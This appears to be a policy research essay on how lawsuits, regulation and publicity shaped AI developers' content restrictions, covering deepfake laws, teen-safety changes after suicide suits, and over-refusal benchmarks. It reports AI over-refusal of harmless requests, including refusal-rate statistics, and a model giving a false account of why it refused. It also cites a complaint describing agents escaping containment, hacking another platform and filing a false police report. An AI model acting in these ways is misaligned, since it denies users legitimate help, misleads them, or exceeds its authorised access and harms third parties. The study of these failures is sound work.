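State governments can sue on behalf of people who would never bring a case themselves. Virginia and Oregon did so on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that X misled the public in January about how much it had restricted Grok, and that limiting the tool to paying users only made the abuse profitable (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had tightened protections promptly and that people who misuse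 Grok should be prosecuted.

Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. If a court found 10,000 of them, the penalty would be $25 million. No victim would have to hire a lawyer or reveal her name. New Mexico has since filed a similar case that also names Musk personally, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

The European Commission has been slower. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission's investigation was still unfinished in early December. The Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but X's three annual reports didn't mention Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or just better enforcement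 of the ones it had.

### Laws that protect everyone

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims a faster remedy than a lawsuit. Its sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, told the Senate about parents who had reported a fake nude image of their daughter to a social media company without success (Congressional Record, *Unanimous Consent Requests*, 2024). Snapchat removed fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, only after Cruz's office intervened, which is help most families can't rely on.

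The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. From May 2026 it also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A request costs nothing, and the victim doesn't need to be famous, hire a lawyer or prove a financial loss. The act is probably the most important exception to the pattern in which protection goes to people who can threaten a lawsuit.

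The removal duty began four months too late for the first Grok victims, and it wouldn't have helped all of them. The act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. The duty applies only to platforms where people share material, so it doesn't cover every private use of an image generator. It also depends on a complaint, which means the victim has to find the image first.

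The act may also lead platforms to remove lawful images. It protects them from liability if they do so in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no right to a counter-notice. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody gets treated worse online. A request from him to remove an unflattering cartoon wouldn't be valid, but a platform with 48 hours to decide might comply rather than dispute a president's request.

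The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go beyond sexual images by giving everyone a property right in realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it in June 2026, with penalties of up to $750,000 per work for platforms that don't make a good-faith effort to remove unauthorized copies. On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Marsha Blackburn's attempt to pass it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

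The bill would give a nurse the same basic right as a film star, but she might benefit less from it. An amendment limits liability when a deepfake resembles a non-famous person by coincidence. That is sensible because an invented face will always resemble someone, but it could leave the nurse arguing about whether a resemblance was accidental. Hardly anyone would believe that a video of Tom Cruise was a coincidence. The bill also targets tools "primarily designed" to make unauthorized copies, so that provision might not cover a general-purpose image generator.

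Denmark's government proposed a similar right in June 2025, through an amendment to its copyright law. It would let anyone demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face, body or voice shared without their consent, and the right would last for 50 years after death. The government planned for it to take effect in March 2026. Unlike the American right of publicity, the Danish proposal doesn't depend on commercial use, so it would also cover imitations shared to humiliate a classmate.

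### The cost to satire and commentary

Both proposals make exceptions for satire and parody. Denmark's also covers criticism of the powerful, but it excludes imitations that are misinformation and could seriously harm someone. Getting a platform to apply these exceptions is much harder than writing them into a statute. Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a parody video of a senator and thinks there is a 1% chance that a court would find it unlawful. With a maximum penalty of $750,000, the expected penalty for leaving the video up could be as high as $7,500, while the video might earn the platform a few dollars.

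The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that NO FAKES will "make it easier to suppress commentary, satire and other lawful speech" (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2026). Cruz has also questioned whether the bill protects AI parody well enough. The RIAA, the American record industry's trade group, replies that the bill now includes a counter-notice process. That is an improvement over the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but hardly anyone used counter-notices under copyright law, and a topical joke may be out of date by the time a platform restores it.

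Broad rules can also be poorly drafted. Minnesota banned AI tools that undress people in images, and a federal judge refused to block the law in September 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback* (2026) reports. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is also critical of such tools but argues that the law isn't narrowly tailored. A developer worried about a vague rule may block medical illustrations or swimwear advertisements as well as abusive images.

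Still, how much satire wider protection prevents depends heavily on what the rule prohibits. Refusing to generate images that undress real people without their consent prevents very little, and a developer can apply that rule to everyone without deciding who is famous. Letting people veto any realistic depiction of themselves would prevent much more, especially when they hold power. I think this makes the case for a general ban on non-consensual sexual images far stronger than the case for a general right to control one's likeness.

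The King videos fall between the two. Many of them were racist, and his family had good reason to object. But a block on King's likeness also stops a history teacher from showing her class how one of his unfilmed speeches might have looked. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but gave estates the final decision. It could instead have tried to block degrading videos of any dead person and allow the teacher's. That would have protected Malcolm X without his heirs having to complain, but OpenAI would have had to judge each video, which is much harder than recognizing King.

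## Subjects that developers restricted after being sued

Defamation and likeness claims come from people an AI system described or copied. In other lawsuits, the injured person is the chatbot's user or someone the user went on to hurt. A developer can respond to these suits by restricting a whole subject, which affects far more people than blocking a name, because almost anyone might want to ask about depression, a prescription or a song.

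The table compares four subjects that have led to lawsuits.

| Subject | Main claim | What changed | Developer's stated reason | Wider than the alleged harm? | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and minors | Chatbots contributed to teenagers' deaths | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025; OpenAI added parental controls and age prediction | News reports, regulators' questions, expert advice | Yes | Teenagers lost harmless conversations; some adults got the teen version |
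| Violence | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting | OpenAI announced better detection of planned harm in May 2026 | Risk can emerge gradually | Probably not | None documented in ordinary chats |
| Health and legal advice | Bad advice delayed or disrupted treatment | OpenAI reworded its policy in October 2025 | The model's behavior had not changed | No | None documented |
| Song lyrics | Models reproduced lyrics without permission | Anthropic agreed in January 2025 to keep its filters | Consistent with its existing efforts | Unclear | Probably small |

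### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a role-playing service, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had died by suicide after months of talking to one of the company's chatbots. In the suit, Garcia blamed a lack of safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

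The company announced new safety features on October 23, 2024, and linked to them in its X post offering the family condolences, so the death, or the attention it received, almost certainly prompted the announcement. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that more features followed in December, days after parents filed a second suit over a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old.

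A year later, on October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced a much broader restriction. By November 25, it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users would have to leave. The company cited news reports, questions from regulators, and concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

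The announcement did not mention the lawsuits, as Futurism points out, and the chief executive declined to discuss them. But a company defending a lawsuit has a reason not to say that the lawsuit prompted a safety improvement. Under American evidence rules, plaintiffs generally cannot use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence, but they may be able to use what the company says about why it made the improvement. The company's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of whether the lawsuits influenced the change.

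The legal risk was serious by then. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge in Garcia's case had let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They also settled four related cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

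Character.AI's ban covered far more than the kinds of conversations in the lawsuits. A 16-year-old who practiced Spanish with an imaginary shopkeeper, for example, could no longer do so. This does not count as over-refusal, because Character.AI changed its own rules and the software followed them. A study that only checks whether models refuse things their developers allow would miss this loss.

The ban's breadth is easier to defend if the danger is emotional dependence, as Character.AI's explanation suggests. A filter for sexual or violent content would not prevent a lonely teenager from becoming attached to a polite chatbot. But abruptly ending that attachment could also hurt the teenager. A bioethics professor at Berkeley feared that the ban could put some teenagers at risk of self-harm and asked California to warn the public, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch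 Kids*. The company phased the ban in slowly. Child safety advocates praised the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), though others questioned how the company would verify ages. There seems to be no public data on how the two million users fared afterwards.

### ChatGPT after the Raine suit

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

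OpenAI announced these changes before and after the suit:

- August 4, 2025: reminders to take breaks, and plans for better tools to detect distress.
- August 26: plans for parental controls and easier access to emergency help.
- September 2: parental controls within a month, and a system to send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer.
- October 27: a retrained default model that handled distress better.
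- January 20, 2026: software that estimates whether a user is under 18.
- May 14: short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but that its safety training could become less reliable after many messages. The company could try to fix this specific technical failure without making the chatbot avoid the subject of suicide.

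OpenAI's own evidence that ChatGPT improved is fairly good. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses about suicide and self-harm fell short of the company's standards 65% less often after the update. The new model met those standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, up from 77%. Clinicians judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. None of these figures measures whether fewer users came to harm.

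There is much less evidence on legitimate questions. The same post acknowledges that a system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real emergencies. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would correctly flag 45 of every 100,000 messages and wrongly flag about 1,000, so roughly 96% of its alarms would be false.

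After a false alarm, ChatGPT might only add a hotline number or answer more slowly, which barely inconveniences the user. It might also refuse to help a bereaved father understand his daughter's last messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that users of ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the new safety notes. That is reassuring, but it doesn't cover conversations like the father's, which are the most likely to be mishandled.

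Age prediction has a more visible drawback because it can misclassify adults as teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the software uses clues such as the times of day when someone is active, and applies the teen restrictions when the person's age is uncertain. These limit romantic role play, graphic violence and depictions of self-harm. A misclassified adult novelist can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults did get stuck in the teen version, but without an error rate it is impossible to say how common this was.

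Some of the changes did not restrict what users could discuss. OpenAI later announced that adults could name a trusted contact, extending a system that already alerted parents when a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. A call from someone they trust may help a suicidal user more than a chatbot that changes the subject.

### Why timing doesn't settle the cause

Three weeks before the Raine suit was filed on August 26, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) already described work with more than 90 physicians on conversations about distress. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that the work was under way and that the company was announcing its plans early. The suit may therefore have sped up the announcement without causing the changes themselves.

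A restriction that predates a lawsuit can still be a response to a legal threat, because lawyers may contact a company months before they file. A company may also act because a competitor was sued. Garcia's case against Character.AI was ten months old when the Raines sued OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers had presumably read her complaint.

Lawsuits over children's deaths also attract reporters and politicians. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and other companies to explain how they protected young users. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill on AI companions the day before Character.AI announced its ban. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the ban to both regulators and the lawsuits, and the public dates don't show how much each contributed.

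Meta, by comparison, announced restrictions without facing a wrongful-death suit over its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks, Meta said it would train them not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. Press coverage and anger from senators were evidently enough to prompt the change.

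Developers can also have commercial reasons to add safeguards. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content* reports that OpenAI needed to estimate users' ages to offer an adult mode. The company could have built the same software even if nobody had sued, because it would have had to keep children out of that mode.

The Raines asked for age checks, parental controls, and a feature that would end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's August 4 post had not mentioned parental controls, but the company announced them on the day of the suit and launched them the next month. The suit, or the publicity around it, probably at least sped up their release. OpenAI didn't adopt the third demand, and its models still try to support someone who mentions suicide. The company might have ended every such conversation if it had cared only about avoiding liability.

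In February 2026, OpenAI promised in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to keep improving the technology "independent of any litigation". Internal schedules and emails could show whether litigation has influenced its changes. The plaintiffs may get them, because a California court has coordinated the Raine suit with others in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). If OpenAI had scheduled parental controls for September before it heard from the Raines, the suit had much less to do with those controls than the public timeline suggests.

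### The Florida State University shooting

For violence, timing is even weaker evidence that a lawsuit led to the restriction. On May 11, 2026, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on how to carry it out. Martin (2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*) reports that state authorities had already disclosed some of the chatbot's answers. Three days after she sued, OpenAI announced the safety notes, which cover harm to others as well as self-harm.

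OpenAI could not have designed, trained and tested that system in three days. The earlier disclosures may have influenced the system, but the company says it had worked with mental health experts on such problems for more than two years. Someone who saw only the two dates in May would probably overestimate the lawsuit's influence.

The company reported that safe responses improved by 16% for harm to others in long single conversations, and by 52% across several conversations with its default model. It did not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many responses were still unsafe. A 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%.

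OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting. IBTimes UK's *If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges* reports that the company defends ChatGPT as a factual and lawful tool. In court, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

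The argument about knowledge has some merit. Many questions whose answers would help an attacker are harmless when a student or a security guard asks them. Refusing them all would make ChatGPT worse for millions of people, and attackers could still find most of the answers with a search engine. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who learns that a patient is dangerous may have to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows a few dozen patients well, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who may be joking, writing fiction or lying.

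OpenAI's own safety work, however, weakens the defense that it couldn't have known about an attacker. In August 2025, the company said that when users seemed to be planning violence, it sent their conversations to human reviewers, who could ban the users or refer an imminent threat to the police. The defense will become harder to make as this system improves, so treating every missed warning as negligence could discourage developers from looking for danger.

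So far there is no good evidence that the suit led OpenAI to stop its models from discussing guns or crime. Its announced approach is narrower than a ban on the subject, because the system can answer a question in one conversation and refuse the same question in another. One drawback is that users lose some privacy, since the system keeps temporary notes about worrying things they said earlier.

Florida filed its own suit on June 1, 2026, accusing OpenAI of aiding mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). No court has decided in either case whether a developer owes anything to the victims of a user's crime.

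### The health advice ban that wasn't

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its usage policies, which prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. News sites and social media users reported that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions, and many assumed that OpenAI was afraid of being sued.

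Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied on X that this was not a new rule and that the model's behavior had not changed. An earlier version of the policies had prohibited companies building on OpenAI's models from giving tailored medical or legal advice without a qualified professional's review. OpenAI had moved similar language into a single list that covered all its products.

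A model doesn't automatically refuse everything that a usage policy prohibits. The policy's wording could still help OpenAI in court, where the company might argue that a patient who followed ChatGPT's advice without seeing a doctor had broken the rules. Like a disclaimer, the wording would shift some of the blame to the user without making the advice safer or harder to get.

OpenAI's other conduct fits Singhal's account and makes it unlikely that the company was trying to get out of health advice. In August 2025 it had promoted ChatGPT as a way to understand lab results. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, and the following month it was still advertising help with complicated healthcare systems.

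The lawsuits over health advice came later. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that this was practicing medicine without a license. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, citing dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among the harms.

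The policy predates these suits, so they can't have caused it, and no known restriction on health questions has followed them. A restriction may still come, because some of the cases are only weeks or months old and a large verdict could lead the company to add one.

The blocking rule described earlier suggests why OpenAI has resisted a complete ban on health answers. If 100 million people each asked one health question a week and each answer earned the company a cent, refusing them all would cost $52 million a year. If each serious lawsuit cost $10 million, a ban would save money only if OpenAI expected more than five a year. A narrower rule would be much cheaper. ChatGPT could decline to design a schedule for stopping a prescribed drug but still explain what to do when somebody has a seizure. That restriction might have prevented the death alleged in the epilepsy suit, while a ban on the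 whole subject could lead to other deaths.

### Song lyrics

Lyrics are a much easier subject for a developer to give up. In October 2023, several music publishers, including Concord and Universal, sued Anthropic over at least 500 songs. In one of their examples, Claude answered a request for a song about Buddy Holly's death with lines from Don McLean's "American Pie".

In January 2025 a judge approved a partial agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers suing it over song lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate and respond if the publishers reported a failure. It admitted no wrongdoing and said the agreement was consistent with its existing priorities. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could train Claude on the lyrics.

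The agreement shows that a lawsuit can make a restriction hard to remove. Anthropic could loosen an ordinary safety filter after users complained, but loosening these guardrails could breach the agreement, which a court approved. The agreement isn't evidence that the suit created the guardrails, because they already existed.

The financial incentives for lyrics are also the opposite of those for health advice. If each answer earned one cent, a million requests for lyrics a week would bring in $520,000 a year. At the maximum of $150,000 per song for willful infringement, 500 songs could cost Anthropic $75 million. Fans can find lyrics on licensed websites, so the restriction probably does users little harm, unless it also blocks a critic quoting two lines or a teacher asking for a nineteenth-century hymn.

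In Germany, filtering a model's output may not be enough to avoid copyright liability. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", after ChatGPT produced their lyrics in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court largely ruled for GEMA. It held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output, and found that the model itself contained unlawful copies because it could reproduce the lyrics. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling and said it concerned a limited set of lyrics.

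A filter would block the output but leave the copies in the model. If both the ruling and the Hamburg regulator's view that language models store no personal data stood, a songwriter could demand that a chorus be removed from a model in Germany, while a man whom the same model falsely called a murderer might get only a filter.

The Raines similarly alleged, according to Bloomberg Government, that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but let their son's conversations about self-harm continue. Record labels and publishers had been suing AI companies for years, and the difference may partly reflect that pressure. But software can compare an answer with a known lyric fairly easily, whereas recognizing despair in a long conversation is difficult. Cutting off a suicidal teenager could also cause harm, a risk that doesn't arise when a model refuses to print lyrics. The comparison is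 therefore fairer as a criticism of how much effort OpenAI put into each problem than as an argument that it should have refused both.

### Gemini's limits on election questions

Google restricted answers about elections without a lawsuit prompting it. In December 2023, it said it would limit the election questions its chatbot, then called Bard, would answer ahead of the 2024 US vote. By March 2024, it was applying similar limits to Gemini in other countries with elections, including India. Google said it was acting out of an abundance of caution, and Gemini directed users to Google Search.

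Political pressure may have strengthened Google's election limits. In February 2024 an Indian minister said Gemini's answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi broke the law, and Google apologized for historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini's image generator. But Google had announced the limits before either dispute, so neither can explain the original decision.

The limits were broad enough that Gemini sometimes declined to name the sitting president when the news site TechCrunch tested it in March 2025, months after the US election. A false answer would embarrass Google but would hardly give anyone a valuable legal claim. Google also lost unusually little by refusing, because a user who went to its search engine instead was still its customer.

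This case shows that refusals about powerful people can have causes other than lawsuits. In 2024, Google's general policy on elections would have led Gemini to refuse a question about a senator's voting record even without a legal threat, though a user might have suspected one from the senator's lawyers.

### Harms with no obvious plaintiff

A chatbot's answers about elections can do damage without leading to a lawsuit. If it gives 10,000 people the wrong registration deadline, each may lose the chance to vote, but a vote has no market price and few of them would hire a lawyer. If it refuses to answer and some of them miss the deadline, they have even less of a claim. A developer that responded only to legal risk would put little effort into preventing either harm.

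The states suing OpenAI are trying to address some of these harms. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states allege damage to users' critical thinking, which one student could hardly prove in her own suit. The attorneys general mainly argue that OpenAI misled consumers about how safe and reliable ChatGPT was. That may be easier to prove than the damage, but it could also encourage the company to promise less instead of changing the product.

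Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of unfair business practices. It describes AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's protected systems and hacked another company's platform, and an Anthropic agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Most of the people at greatest risk from such failures have no relationship with the companies, and many haven't been hurt yet.

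The groups want court orders, not damages. They may have trouble establishing standing, because California's unfair competition law allows private plaintiffs to sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by showing that it had to divert resources to counter a threat to its mission. So the groups will probably have to discuss their own staff time and budgets before a judge considers whether the AI companies can control their agents.

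## Measuring whether refusals follow legal risk

The lawsuits and product changes described so far are the ones that became public. To find out whether a chatbot systematically treats some people more carefully than others, researchers would have to ask it the same questions about many people and compare the answers. Plenty of tests count refusals, but hardly any vary the person a question is about. No published study seems to compare answers about people who threatened to sue a developer with answers about similar people who didn't.

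### How researchers count refusals

A test of over-refusal needs questions that sound dangerous but aren't. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 of them, written by hand, such as where to buy a can of coke and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system instructions, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and partly refused another 22%. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused only 6.4% outright.

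Röttger and colleagues think the models were overreacting to certain words. If "kill" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model may later refuse to explain how to kill weeds. Killing weeds gives nobody grounds to sue, so refusals like this have nothing to do with a potential claimant. They can also be easy to reduce. Meta dropped Llama 2's system instructions after criticism, and without them the model's outright refusals fell to 14%.

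*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used models to write and screen its test questions. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as several harmless ones, and three other models voted on which were safe enough to keep. This produced 80,000 questions in ten categories, including privacy. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%, but newer models usually refused less than their predecessors.

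The researchers designed the questions to provoke refusals, so ordinary users met far fewer refusals than this. OR-Bench's hard subset is even less typical, because it contains about 1,000 safe questions that several leading models had already refused.

By 2026 the older tests had become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless questions.

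Refusal rates are also high in a few technical subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the biology questions written as legitimate research requests. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models on simulating computer environments. Four Claude models refused about 57% of the tasks, nearly all because of a cybersecurity filter, while the other 16 refused none. Anthropic acknowledges that the filters on Claude Fable 5.1 will keep blocking some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution." These refusals probably reflect fear of hackers and biological weapons much more than fear of defamation suits.

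A single refusal rate can also combine blocks by a filter with refusals by the model. A filter blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench questions, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused about three quarters of the total. This distinction matters for name blocks because ChatGPT's filter on six names didn't operate in OpenAI's API. Researchers usually test models through an API, so they would have missed those blocks even if they had asked about all six people.

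XSTest comes closest to varying the person asked about, with 25 privacy questions about public figures and institutions and 25 about fictional characters. But the questions also differ. One asks for Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth and another for James Bond's social security number, so a difference in refusals could come from either the person or the question. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varies the persona a model is given, not the person it is asked about, and found that the choice of model affected refusals most.

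### What happens when the question names a politician

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real people. It uses answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about [name]" for 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Of about 156,000 answers, 3.3% were refusals, and another 8.8% described somebody else or were otherwise too unreliable to use.

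Noels and colleagues grouped the people they asked about by birthplace, not by fame or by whether they had threatened to sue. Two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google was limiting Gemini's answers about elections in that period, which may explain part of Gemini's pattern without any legal threats from politicians.

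The study also looked for omissions, which a count of refusals misses. When at least 80% of the models linked someone to an international crime such as genocide, the researchers checked which models left it out. Among the 310 figures from developed countries outside the United States who met this threshold, GPT-4o omitted at least one such accusation for 9%. Some omissions may only reflect shorter answers. But a politician gains more from a fluent biography that leaves out the war crimes than from an error message, because a user who sees an error message at least knows that something is missing.

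Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia article in six languages, so the study can't show how models treat less prominent people, such as city councilors or nurses. Some of the refusals only stated that the model didn't recognize the name. That is the right response when a model has no information about someone, and counting it as a refusal will make models look more protective of obscure people than they are.

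The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether refusals follow the law. In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The models refused 34% of the requests about those five and 14% of those about the other five. The researchers sent every request from Australia, where the flyers would have been legal.

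Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers requested against President Trump and none of the five against President Xi. Some of its refusals included the claim that it didn't criticize any political leader. The Oversight Board rightly warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable.

The threat of a lawsuit doesn't easily explain these results. Thailand's king is unlikely to sue Anthropic over a flyer made in Brisbane. The models may have learned from their training data that criticizing him is dangerous, or the developers may have wanted to avoid trouble with governments. A purely legal explanation also fits Taiwan poorly, because Taiwan protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five flyers about Taiwan's president, the same number as for Turkey's. Both presidents are subjects of bitter political disputes, which may matter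 more than their countries' speech laws.

The Oversight Board asked AI models about named leaders, offices, institutions and governments, but did not analyze whether refusals differed among them. Its data might still show whether naming a person makes a refusal more likely. The data couldn't show much about how fame affects refusals, because nearly all the named people were heads of state or government.

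### Refusals on contested subjects

The Future of Free Speech (2025) gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests each. Some asked for the arguments behind a position and others for a Facebook post promoting it. The subjects included whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments, and whether Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro should be in jail. The researchers had tested models from three of the companies in February 2024, with fewer requests:

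| Company | Refused, February 2024 | Refused, August–September 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 64% | 27% |
| Google | 54% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 20% |

Of the other five companies, xAI's model refused nothing and Alibaba's refused 47%. All of Claude's refusals concerned Facebook posts.

Refusals fell at all three companies while people were filing more lawsuits over AI output, including those by Megan Garcia, the Raines and Robby Starbuck. This is weak evidence against the idea that legal exposure was making models more reluctant in general, because an essay on reparations exposes a developer to hardly any legal risk. Legal pressure could have made models more careful about named people while commercial pressure made them more willing to discuss politics.

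SpeechMap, a public project by the pseudonymous developer xlr8harder, found a different trend at OpenAI. According to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*, OpenAI's models became more likely over time to avoid political requests, though the GPT-4.1 models of 2025 reversed this slightly. xAI's Grok 3 was the most permissive. SpeechMap uses AI models to judge the answers, and its developer acknowledges that these models may be biased. The two projects also used different questions and compared different versions, so both could be right.

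Results for a single model family can vary widely too. Meta's Llama 4 refused 5% of The Future of Free Speech's requests. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations where a simulated user directly asked for its opinion, but in 1% or fewer of those where the user argued with it. Anyone comparing refusals about a senator and a plumber would need to ask about both in exactly the same way.

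### Why obscure people may face more errors

A chatbot can treat prominent people better even if its developer never worried about them. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models did better on questions whose terms appeared often in their training data. On one benchmark that grouped facts by the popularity of their subjects, models did especially poorly on subjects of middling or low popularity.

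Suppose a chatbot makes a false statement in 1% of its answers about a senator and 20% of its answers about a nurse. If people ask about the senator a million times a year and about the nurse 200 times, it gives 10,000 false answers about the senator and 40 about the nurse. The senator has more falsehoods to complain about, but someone who asks about the nurse is 20 times as likely to be misinformed. That person may be an employer deciding whether to hire her, with no newspaper coverage to check the answer against.

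This uneven protection would exist even if no lawyer had ever written to the developer, and even in a country with no defamation law.

The gap between famous and obscure subjects may not always be this large. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) checked a collection of facts that researchers had built by asking one model about a subject, then about the people and things in its answers, and so on. About 74% of the model's statements about people were true, and its statements didn't become significantly less accurate as the subjects became more obscure. But the collection grew only through subjects the model mentioned, so it would leave out a nurse the model had never mentioned, who is the kind of person it would have to guess about.

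A model trained to say "I don't know" instead of guessing will give more non-answers about obscure people, and most of them will reflect a real lack of information. Researchers would need to separate "I don't know who that is" from "I can't discuss that person", because only the second suggests that the developer or the model is protecting someone.

### Privacy rules predict a different pattern

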